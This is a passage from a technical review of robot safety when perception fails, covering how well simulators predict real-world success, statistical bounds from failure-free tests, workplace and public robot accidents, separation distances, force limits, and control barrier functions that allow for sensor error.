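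When Li and colleagues varied the weight of a drink can, the grip of the robot's fingers and the stiffness of a drawer, success rates changed by up to 15%. The order of the policies hardly changed, so the simplifications mattered little for choosing between policies. They can matter much more for predicting whether a robot will drop something. In the earlier example, the robot's fingers could hold the glass because the coefficient of friction was 0.4. If the real glass is wet and the coefficient is 0.25, they can hold only 2.5 newtons. The glass weighs 2.9 newtons, so the robot would drop it every time in the kitchen, even though it never dropped it in the simulator.

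Sensor noise is hard to simulate because real errors tend to come in runs. Suppose a detector misses a van in 10% of camera frames. If a simulator makes each miss independent of the last, the detector will miss the van five times in a row in only one of every 100,000 five-frame sequences, so the planner will rarely face such a run. On a real road, low sun might hide the van in all five frames, so a run of five misses could be almost as common as a single miss. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) concludes that real tests remain central for perception, because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. INT-ACT and most of the household planning benchmarks also ran without a real robot, so these problems limit their results too.

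Some developers now replace the physics engine with a model that has learned from video to predict what the cameras will show after each action, so they don't have to build every object by hand. But *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that earlier models of this kind got movements wrong, let the robot's pose drift and lost fine detail over long runs. *Physical Canvas* (2026) predicts touch as well as images, which should help with contact, since a video may look the same whether a grip is firm or about to slip. Like the policies that predict an outcome first, a learned simulator can show successes that are physically impossible, so it needs checking against real trials at least as much as a physics engine does.

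### Do simulated results match real ones?

To check a simulator, researchers run several policies both in it and on a real robot. They usually compare the two sets of success rates using the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if the real rates rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if the real rates fall in a straight line as the simulated ones rise.

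For six policies on one of SIMPLER's two robots, the correlation between success rates in simulation and in the real world averaged 0.924 over three kinds of task. Using the policies' prediction errors on recorded demonstrations instead of simulation gave an average of only 0.308, so open-loop scores are a poor guide to real performance for robot arms as well as cars.

Li and colleagues added a second measure because r can change a lot when the policies are nearly equal. For each policy, this measure finds the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 50% and 48% of the time. If a simulator swaps the last two, its score is (0 + 2 + 2)/3, or 1.3 percentage points, and the mistake hardly matters. If it swaps the first two, its score is (30 +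 30 + 0)/3, or 20 points, and it would lead a developer to choose a much worse policy. SIMPLER scored 5.6 points, compared with 37.5 for the errors on recordings.

The simulator also predicted that a policy called Octo-Base would be sensitive to the appearance of the robot's arm, which nobody had tested on a real robot. Octo-Base's success rate in simulation rose from 0% to 29.3% when the researchers changed the simulated arm's colours to match the real arm. They then covered a real arm in gift wrap, and this again hurt Octo-Base's performance more than another policy's.

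The real-world performance of newer policies has been harder to predict from simulation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five of these policies, including π0.5, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. It changed one aspect of the scene at a time and calculated the correlation (r) between simulated and real results for each kind of change.

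| What changed | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the scene | 0.701 | 0.241 | 0.672 |
| Layout | 0.420 | 0.858 | 0.865 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.086 | 0.987 | 0.722 |
| Object to handle | Not tested | 0.814 | 0.882 |
| Average | 0.402 | 0.725 | 0.785 |

SIMPLER's drop from 0.924 to 0.402 probably has several causes. The new tests used a different robot and different tasks. The original six policies also included one that had barely begun training, and it is easier to distinguish a barely trained policy from a well-trained one than to rank five well-trained policies.

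The individual figures are uncertain too, because with only five policies, two unrelated lists of scores would give an r of 0.8 or more about one time in twenty. The averages are steadier and suggest that REALM and VLA-Arena are useful for ranking these policies, though with clear gaps, such as VLA-Arena's 0.241 for changes in appearance.

Briefly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised REALM's average from 0.785 to 0.878, apparently because unfamiliarity with simulated images no longer made the policies fail. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. After twenty, REALM was worse at showing which kinds of change harm a policy most than it was without fine-tuning, perhaps because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

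A simulator's success rates can be wrong even when they correlate perfectly with real ones. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation but 60%, 40% and 20% of the time on a real robot, the correlation (r) is 1. A developer could safely use that simulator to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether the robot was ready for a kitchen, because the best policy would fail four times in ten on the real robot, compared with one in ten in simulation.

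### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues use a small number of real trials to correct the level. They run some trials twice, once on the real robot and once in a simulated copy of the same scene, and they run many more in simulation alone. The estimate of the real average is

estimate = (average of all simulated scores) + (average of real − simulated, over the pairs)

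Suppose a robot scores 80% over 1,000 simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, which run the same scenes in simulation and in reality, it scores 78% in simulation and 66% in reality. The simulator overstates the score by 12 points, so the estimate of the robot's real-world score is 68%. The simulated trials cover more objects and positions than real trials could. The pairs remove the simulator's bias on average, as long as the paired scenes are a random sample of all the scenes.

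So far, the method has only modestly reduced the number of real trials needed. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations of one policy, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. That took over 25% fewer real trials than reaching the same precision with real trials alone. For π0, the reduction was over 20%.

More simulation eventually stops helping, because the correction is estimated only from the paired real and simulated trials, and that estimate is uncertain. The method beats real trials alone only if the difference between the real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If both sets of scores have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − r), which is smaller than σ² only when r is above 0.5. In the two successful tests, r was 0.72 and 0.59. In a third test, with easier starting positions, r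 was about −0.05 and the method saved no real trials.

Developers can also choose their real trials more carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) chooses which camera positions, table heights and object positions to test within a budget of 100 trials. But a team that deliberately picks the hardest cases has to correct for that choice before using the results as a failure rate.

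### When no trial has failed

Many dangerous failures are too rare to appear in a few dozen trials, and a test without failures is easy to overrate. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, it will get through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

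(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier estimate for road deaths over 270 million miles rests on the same reasoning.

Suppose a company tests its driverless car at 300 lane closures, and the car never enters one. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the company's fleet then meets 2,000 closures a month, the test result is consistent with up to 20 cars a month driving into roadworks. The company would need 30,000 closures without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000. One failure among the original 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

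The 300 trials also have to be independent and similar to the situations the cars will meet later. If the company used 30 layouts ten times each, and the car nearly always did the same thing in the same layout, the test would provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and the bound would be closer to 10%. Trials run before a software update may not apply to the new version, as Waymo's trouble with school buses showed.

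It is easy to run 30,000 trials in simulation, but the bound then applies only to the simulator. Pairing simulated trials with real ones does not solve this problem for rare events. If 60 real trials all agree with their simulated copies, then by the rule of three, the two could still disagree in up to 5% of trials. The real failure rate could therefore be as high as 5%, even if a million simulated trials had no failures.

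Random testing can miss dangerous perception errors, so it is worth searching for them deliberately as well. Sadeghi and colleagues first adjusted their driving system until 100 random samples of BEVFusion's typical errors caused no collision in any of five scenarios. Even if this had been a separate test run after the adjustments, it would have shown only that such errors cause a collision less than about 3% of the time in each scenario. The researchers then searched for failures and found errors that made the planner fail in all five scenarios.

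## What protects people near a robot that may have located them wrongly?

No practical number of trials can rule out rare perception errors, so factories have mostly relied on protections that work even when the robot can't tell where people are. A traditional industrial arm has no sensor for people and runs its program even if someone is within reach. A fence is meant to keep people out of that area.

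### What the injury records count

US employers must report amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. The reports leave out lesser injuries and injuries in states that run their own safety programmes.

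*Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017*, by Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, reports 41 deaths found by a keyword search of federal records. The search would have missed any death whose record used none of the keywords.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* found that 75.7% of claims involved robotic arms for "collaborative applications" in a shared workspace. That share is surprisingly high, given that robots designed to work beside people were not yet common in 2001, so the category may be broader than its name suggests. In South Korea, a study of 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 found that robots trapped the worker in over half and struck the worker in a third, according to MSC Direct's *Robots make workplaces safer but bring risks*.

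These figures sort accidents by injury, industry and type of robot or contact, and give little indication of whether a robot had misjudged where somebody was. Some of the Korean cases in which a robot "moves unexpectedly" could have begun with a sensing error, but the category does not separate those from cases in which a colleague pressed the wrong button. Short records typically reveal little about the cause, as with the entry in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* headed "Employee Dies From Chest Injuries When Crushed By Robot Arm". Perception errors are rare in the injury data partly because few robots could perceive people and few reports would have recorded such an error.

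### The 2023 death in Goseong

On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the machine, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The next day, The Korea Times (2023) relayed a report attributed to the police that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* stated this as fact.

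A police official soon contradicted that account, saying it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). Security video indicated that the man had moved near the robot with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it. Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reported that police thought human error was a more likely cause than a machine fault but were still investigating. No final finding appears to be public.

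If the later account is right, the sensor correctly detected a box and the robot reached for it. The machine had no category for people, so a better box detector would not have helped. Switching off the power would have protected the man, but he may have needed it on to test the sensor. For work like that, robots can have an enabling device, a switch that the technician must keep pressed for the arm to move.

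A similar accident had happened at an Australian fertiliser factory. A worker accidentally set off the light sensor that started a palletising robot, and its arm trapped him against steel rollers, according to WorkSafe WA's *Worker fatally injured by a robot palletiser* (2013). The power was still on, and the fence had a gap that people could squeeze through without triggering any safety device.

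In September 2026, another palletising robot killed a man in Goseong County, at a food factory. Two workers had gone in to check a fault. One came out, believed the other had too, and pressed the reset button, according to the company disclosure in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026). The robot acted on the colleague's mistaken belief about where the man was.

Lockout would probably have prevented this death. Each worker who enters puts a personal padlock on the switched-off power supply and keeps the key, so nobody can restart the robot until the last person has come out. This works even when nobody knows who is inside. South Korea's labour ministry found that nobody had applied lockout and that the dead man's usual job was driving a forklift (최, 2026, *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*).

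### Humanoids at public shows

On 12 November 2025, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, and she lost four baby teeth. After watching the museum's video, her mother said the robot approached under an operator's control, took two steps forward and spun with one leg raised, according to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落 赔偿金额中未来美容修复成争议焦点* (2026). The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance during a rehearsal. The mother said there was no barrier and that nobody had given the family the robot's operating logs.

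The robot's operator told the magazine China Newsweek that Unitree had made it. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (中国新闻周刊, 2026) also describes a humanoid that kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show in Urumqi in June 2026. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) covers what appears to be the same event and reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". A robot that performs a fixed routine without checking whether the space is clear may well be functioning as intended when it kicks someone.

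An incident in Chengdu in February 2026 looks more like an error by the machine itself. A humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path, moved toward the crowd, and knocked over and bruised an elderly spectator. The magazine does not give the cause, which could have been a wrong position estimate, a slip or a bad command. None of the three shows had a physical barrier.

### Sensors that do not need to recognise anyone

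A fence works if people cannot get through it while the robot is running, so its gates usually have switches that stop the robot when opened. Many of the worst accidents happen after someone has bypassed these safeguards. In Ireland, a man died after entering through a gate that had been added later and bypassed the safety devices, according to HSA's *Kildare company fined €75,000 after worker was struck and killed* (2025).

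Where people often have to go in and out of the robot's work area, companies use presence sensors. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across an area near the floor and stops the robot if anything solid enters it. A forgotten pallet can therefore cause an unnecessary stop, but the scanner doesn't need to distinguish people from objects to protect them. Manufacturers can test it with a dark cylinder at the edge of its range, since dark objects reflect the least light. The scanner also checks its own electronics and stops the robot if it detects a fault.

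Engineers rate such safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Level d allows an average of one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. Earlier robot rules required level d with a category 3 architecture, in which no single fault can disable the protection. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the new edition no longer requires that architecture if the failure rate is low enough. It also sets the level for each safety function based on its risk, as SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* explains.

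A camera with a neural network can detect people well, but it rarely qualifies as the certified sensor. The failure rate used to determine a performance level mainly covers hardware faults. A network can miss a crouching worker in odd light even when the hardware works perfectly, so its developer needs separate evidence of how often such misses occur.

Such evidence takes a long time to collect. To show with 95% confidence that a detector fails dangerously less than once per million hours, testers need three million hours without a dangerous failure, by the rule of three. A thousand cameras running day and night would need 125 days, and hours spent watching an empty hall would provide little evidence. Adding a second copy of the network doesn't solve the problem, because both copies will probably overlook the same worker.

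Certified 3D cameras exist, but they mostly detect whether something is in a zone, much as a scanner does. Learned vision can still help alongside them by slowing the robot when somebody seems to be approaching, so the scanner has to stop it less often. If the network misses the person, the scanner still stops the robot.

### How far away a person has to be

A robot that shares space with people can adjust its speed to their distance and stop if they come too close, which engineers call speed and separation monitoring. The usual formula for the minimum distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to IBF Solutions, ISO has since moved the specification's content into its main standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025.

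Suppose a person starts walking straight toward the robot. The system needs a reaction time T_r before the brakes take hold, and the robot then needs a stopping time T_s. The person keeps walking at speed v_h for all of that time and covers v_h(T_r + T_s). The robot approaches at speed v_r during the reaction time, covering v_r·T_r, and travels a further S_s while it brakes. The minimum distance is therefore

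S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The last three terms are allowances. C is how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's.

In this example, a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.4 seconds. The specification uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second for people whose speed the system does not measure. The allowances below are invented but plausible.

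| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's travel while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Reach past the boundary, C | Assumed | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty in the person's position, Z_d | Assumed | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty in the robot's position, Z_r | Assumed | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.45 |

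If the sensor could misplace the person by 0.5 metres instead of 0.1, the distance would rise to 1.85 metres. For an arm that can reach 0.8 metres in every direction, the area that people must stay out of while it runs at full speed would grow by 39%, from about 16 to 22 square metres.

How much output the arm loses depends on where people walk. Suppose one person a minute uses an aisle that passes 1.6 metres from the arm's furthest reach. The arm never has to stop for them with the better sensor, but it may stop for each of them with the worse one. If it does, and each stop lasts 6 seconds, it loses a tenth of its working time.

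The robot could slow down instead. If it brakes at the same rate from any speed, it must slow from 1 metre per second to 0.62 to keep working with somebody 1.45 metres away, so each movement takes 60% longer. Close work is affected most. A person 0.8 metres away could work beside the first robot if it moved no faster than 0.36 metres per second, but the second robot would have to stand still because it needs 0.91 metres of separation even at very low speed.

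Treating the worse sensor as accurate would avoid these drawbacks but put the person at risk. If the system allows for an error of 0.1 metres and the real error is 0.5 metres, the robot may still be moving at about half a metre per second when it touches the person in the worst case, where the person also reaches forward and the robot's own position is off by the full 5 centimetres.

Delay can add more to the distance a robot must keep from people than inaccuracy does. Every extra tenth of a second before braking adds 0.26 metres, so a vision model that takes a quarter of a second longer than a scanner adds 0.65 metres, even if it locates people perfectly.

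Z_d also has to bound the error, and a learned detector's typical error is a poor guide to that bound. The detector may be accurate to within 5 centimetres nearly all the time and then miss somebody completely. Increasing Z_d does not help then, because a missed person has no estimated position to add a margin to.

### Limits on force

Another approach is to make contact tolerable, so that the robot doesn't need to know where anyone is. ISO's specification calls this power and force limiting, and lists the force and pressure each part of the body should be able to take. For the chest, the limits in the 2016 text are 140 newtons for a steady squeeze and 280 newtons for a brief blow.

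To turn a force into a speed limit, engineers treat the body as a mass behind a spring. The spring has to absorb the energy of the impact, so

½μv² = F²/(2k), which gives v = F/√(μk)

where F is the force limit, k the stiffness of that part of the body, and v the speed at which robot and person meet. The combined mass μ is m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the effective masses of the robot and the person. The specification models the chest as 40 kilograms behind a spring of 25 newtons per millimetre. A robot with an effective mass of 12 kilograms can therefore meet it at no more than 0.58 metres per second.

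This protection still depends on an estimate, but of the load's weight instead of the person's position. If the same robot is carrying 8 kilograms and its software assumes the gripper is empty, a blow at 0.58 metres per second reaches about 337 newtons, 20% over the limit. The load's shape matters too, since a knife can cut at a force far below these limits.

Force-limited robots must move slowly and carry light loads, which rules out much factory work, including most palletising. They must also release anyone they trap. Trapping was already a known danger in 1984, when an experienced worker died after a robot pinned him against a steel safety pole (NIOSH, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, 1984).

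Some humanoids may be far too strong to rely on such limits. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, alleged in a lawsuit filed in November 2025 that the company's robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

### Robots that fall when they lose power

Cutting the power is a good last resort for a robot arm bolted to the floor, because its brakes lock it in place. A two-legged humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so it falls over without power.

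Treat a humanoid 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kilograms as a stiff, uniform rod that tips over from its feet. Its weight does mgL/2 of work during the fall, where m is its mass and L its height. This becomes energy of rotation, and the top of the rod reaches the floor at

v = √(3gL)

or about 7 metres per second. On the way down, the top passes the height of a small child's head, 1 metre, at about 4.5 metres per second. A real humanoid's knees would probably fold and change the fall, but it still has about 500 joules to lose. It can also hit anyone within 1.7 metres, so the 1.45 metres calculated for the robot arm would not be enough, even if the humanoid stopped walking just as quickly.

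An emergency stop for a humanoid could make it crouch or sit before the power goes off. While it does so, a person walking toward it at 1.6 metres per second keeps getting closer. The movement also depends on the robot's motors, balance sensors and software, which may be faulty at that moment. If somebody bumps into the robot, it may have to take a step to stay upright, and that step could be toward them. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that work on handling falls and hardware faults was growing, but that humanoid research had been slow to adopt the main safety standards. The 2025 standard for robot installations does not apply where the public has access (ISO, 2025).

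Distance is still the simplest protection at a show. A rope 2.5 metres from the robot would probably have kept the children in Xiangyang and Urumqi out of reach of a kick, if the operator had kept the robot in the middle. In Chengdu, where the robot left its path and moved into the crowd, only a solid barrier would have helped.

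## Can a controller guarantee safety when its perception is wrong?

A car or a home robot can't be kept separate from people, so its own software has to keep it from hitting them or other obstacles. A safety filter does this by checking each command just before it reaches the motors. For some filters, control theorists can prove that the robot never leaves a safe region. The basic proof assumes that the filter has the robot's exact position, but researchers have extended it to cover position estimates that are wrong by a limited amount.

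### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres, and define

h = d − 1

The robot is safe as long as h is zero or more. A filter that acted only when h reached zero would be too late for a fast robot, so it also limits how quickly h may fall. A simple limit is

dh/dt ≥ −h

with time in seconds. Driving straight at the wall at speed v reduces h by v metres every second, so the rule becomes v ≤ h. At 5 metres from the wall the robot may travel at up to 4 metres per second, at 2 metres it may travel at 1, and at 1 metre it must stop. If the planner asks for 2 metres per second at a distance of 5 metres, the filter lets the command through. If the planner asks for 6, the filter reduces it to 4.

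Control theorists call h a control barrier function if the robot always has some command that satisfies a limit of this kind. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a region if it never moves outward at the boundary. The modern condition applies throughout the region:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the wall example uses α(h) = h. The filter picks the command closest to the planner's command among those that satisfy the condition. The condition also helps if a gust or a modelling error pushes the robot slightly past the safety boundary, because h is then negative and the condition forces it to rise.

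It can be hard to ensure that a permitted command always exists. The wall example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot 5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second would have to start braking at 4 metres per second squared to follow the rule. If it could brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 8 metres to stop and have only 4, so its h would have to depend on speed as well as distance.

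Now suppose the distance sensor reads half a metre too far. When the robot is actually 1 metre from the wall, the sensor reads 1.5, so the filter still lets the robot approach at half a metre per second. The robot slows down as it gets closer and settles 0.5 metres from the wall, which is half a metre inside the forbidden zone. The value of h that the filter computes never drops below zero, so its log would show no violation.

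The remedy is to subtract the largest possible error from the permitted speed. At an estimated distance of 5 metres, this lowers the limit from 4 metres per second to 3.5. The table shows where the robot ends up if the planner keeps driving it toward the wall.

| Sensor error | Final distance, no allowance | Final distance, 0.5 m allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 0.5 m too far | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| Accurate | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
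| Reads 0.5 m too near | 1.5 m | 2.0 m |

The allowance keeps the robot out of the forbidden zone in all three cases, but it can reduce the usable space by up to a metre.

### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked out the general version. Write ḣ(x̂, u) for the rate at which h would change under a command u if the estimated state x̂ were correct. The filter then requires

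ḣ(x̂, u) − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Both a and b are proportional to the bound on the estimation error. The margin includes a to account for errors in h and in how the robot would move without a command, and b to account for errors in the command's predicted effect. Larger commands therefore need a larger margin. In the wall example, a command has the same effect everywhere, so b is zero. With a equal to 0.5, the limit is 3.5 metres per second.

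The proof needs an error bound that holds for every measurement. Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning research mostly studies average error, which doesn't give such a bound. The proof also assumes that the designer knows the robot's equations of motion and that each measurement uniquely determines the robot's state. A single camera image often doesn't determine the state, because it doesn't show how fast the robot is moving.

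There may be no suitable barrier function if the bound on perception error is too large, as Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) note in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. For example, a robot that must stay 0.8 metres from the walls on both sides needs 1.1 metres on each side if its position estimate may be off by 0.3 metres, so a corridor 2 metres wide is too narrow. Designers often let the software relax the safety condition at a penalty, so that it always returns a command. The robot then keeps running, but it loses the safety guarantee whenever the software relaxes the condition.

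Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the method on a real Segway, a two-wheeled machine that balances itself. They drove it at 1 metre per second toward a line 2 metres ahead. The Segway estimated its position with a camera. They set the error bound at 0.4 metres after comparing camera estimates with more accurate measurements. With an ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds, although its estimated position stayed on the safe side. With the robust filter, both its true and estimated positions stayed behind the line.

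A Segway can't simply brake, because it has to roll forward a little before it can lean back. Cosner and colleagues therefore gave it a backup controller that brings it upright, and the filter allowed only states from which this controller could do so without the Segway crossing the line. They report one scenario, so the test shows that the method can work on a real machine but gives no failure rate.

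In an earlier simulation by Dean and colleagues, a model trained on 800 images estimated a Segway's position and tilt. The Segway again left the safe region with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the robust one. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just over the assumed bound of 0.2, so the proof did not strictly cover that run.

Old readings cause the same kind of problem as wrong ones. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020), an ordinary filter kept a simulated Segway within its limits when it updated 40 times a second, but failed at 20 updates a second and also with a delay of 30 milliseconds. The robot in the wall example tolerates older readings, but even with a perfect sensor it would cross the line if they were more than about 0.37 seconds old.

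### Getting the bound from past errors

Conformal prediction can supply the error bound. Suppose an engineer measures the distance to a wall 99 times with both the robot's sensor and an accurate instrument, then sorts the 99 errors by size. To cover 95% of future errors, the engineer takes the 95th smallest. If that error is 0.5 metres, the filter uses 0.5 metres as its bound.

The reasoning needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. Add one new error to the 99 old ones. If all 100 come from the same conditions, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. In general, with n past errors and a desired coverage c, the bound is the error at rank

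k = ⌈(n + 1)c⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If k is greater than n, the data are too few to give a finite bound. Coverage of 95% needs at least 19 past errors, and 99.9% needs at least 999.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 measurements that the engineer might have collected. Some sets give a bound that is too small, and about one in twenty gives a bound that covers less than 91% of new errors. Engineers can guard against this by choosing a slightly higher rank.

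A larger problem is that the 95% guarantee applies to a single new reading. If a robot takes ten readings a second, its error would exceed the bound about once every two seconds. The barrier function's proof requires a bound that always holds, so it would not apply. One solution is to treat a whole trip or room as a single data point and record only its worst error.

### Robots that change what they see

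In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) took this approach with a four-legged robot that had to cross a room without hitting any chairs. A neural network drew a box around each chair it detected. In each of 400 simulated rooms, the researchers calculated how far the boxes would have to grow to contain every visible chair from every position in a fixed set. They then used conformal prediction to turn the 400 distances into one margin.

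They covered every position so that the margin would hold on any path, because the robot's own movements affect its errors. If they had recorded errors only along the paths the robot took with its original boxes, the guarantee would fail. Adding a margin to the boxes would send the robot along different paths, where it would view the chairs from new angles and make different errors, so the old errors would no longer be a fair sample of the new ones. Robots that learn by copying people have a similar problem when their mistakes take them into situations missing from the demonstrations.

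For comparison, Dixit and colleagues also calculated a margin that was large enough on average over rooms and positions. With a target of 85%, this margin was 2 centimetres, while their own method gave 73 centimetres. The difference is large because a robot looks at a room many times on one trip. If 15% of views contained a mistake and the mistakes were independent, 96% of trips with 20 views would contain at least one mistake.

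The researchers then tested both margins on the real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs. With the small margin, the robot mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. With the large margin, 90% of trials were safe, above the target of 85%. With only 30 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 98%.

Boxes that are 73 centimetres too large on every side could easily block a room. In one type of layout, a 1.8-metre gap shrank to about 0.4 metres. The robot recovered some of this space by combining views. If every enlarged box contains the chair, the area where the boxes overlap does too, and that area shrinks as the robot moves.

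Some loss of performance remained. In simulation, Dixit and colleagues also tried using some of the 400 rooms to improve the detector, then using the rest to calculate the margin.

| Rooms for training | Rooms for the margin | Margin | Goal reached | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% | 0% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% | 0% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% | 0% |

Because only 100 rooms were left for setting the margin, the method used a more cautious one, and the robot reached its goal less often.

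The guarantee covers stationary, visible objects in rooms like the 400 simulated ones. It would not cover a child who runs into the room, or a room full of glass tables. A target of 85% also permits a collision in about one room in seven, which is far too many for a robot near people. Raising the target to 99.9% would take at least 999 simulated rooms, and the margin would be close to the largest error in any of them.

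### Checking a controller before it runs

Engineers can also try to prove in advance that a particular controller is safe with a particular camera. Much of this research uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and the error in its heading. A simple hand-written controller then uses these estimates to steer.

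In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used a flight simulator to look for failures. The plane started up to 8 metres off the centreline and had to get within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55.2% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. They then repeated the failed runs but gave the controller the plane's true position and heading. The plane met the requirement every time, so all the failures came from perception.

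Ordinary features of an airport caused some of the failures. The network did badly on clear afternoons, when the plane's own shadow moved across the image, and switching off shadows in the simulator removed the problem. It also steered the plane off the runway where a crossing runway interrupted the painted lines. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 83% and cut the rate of leaving the runway to 0.6%, but the crossing still caused problems. Darkness also causes errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports TaxiNet's results for one combination of position and heading. In bright images, the network identified the state correctly 964 times and mistook it for a particular neighbouring state 44 times. In dark images, the counts were 499 and 621.

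Simulated runs can find failures but can't prove that there are none. A proof has to cover every image the camera might produce, and nobody can write down the set of all pictures that look like a runway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network, called a generator. It takes the plane's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, and produces an 8-by-16-pixel image. The generator and controller together form one network that converts position and heading into a steering angle.

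Katz and colleagues divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could lead to, then used those angles to find which cells the plane might reach next. Working backwards from the edge of the runway, they identified the starting cells from which the plane could leave it. The method overestimates where the plane might go, so any cell it shows to be safe is safe for those images, but the other cells could be safe or unsafe. They proved that the plane stays on the runway from any starting position with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds.

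The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Its training images came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof might therefore not cover shadows and runway crossings like those Boeing's system failed on. The researchers also excluded the ends of the generator's range, where it produced distorted images. To see how much the generator missed, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could generate. This check is useful, but it can't reveal conditions that are also missing from the training images.

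Lin and colleagues avoid images by assuming only that the estimate is wrong by at most a fixed amount. They treat the error as an opponent that always picks the worst value, and calculate every starting point from which it could force a failure. This needs no generator, but it needs a trustworthy bound. The controller that Katz and colleagues studied steers by

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

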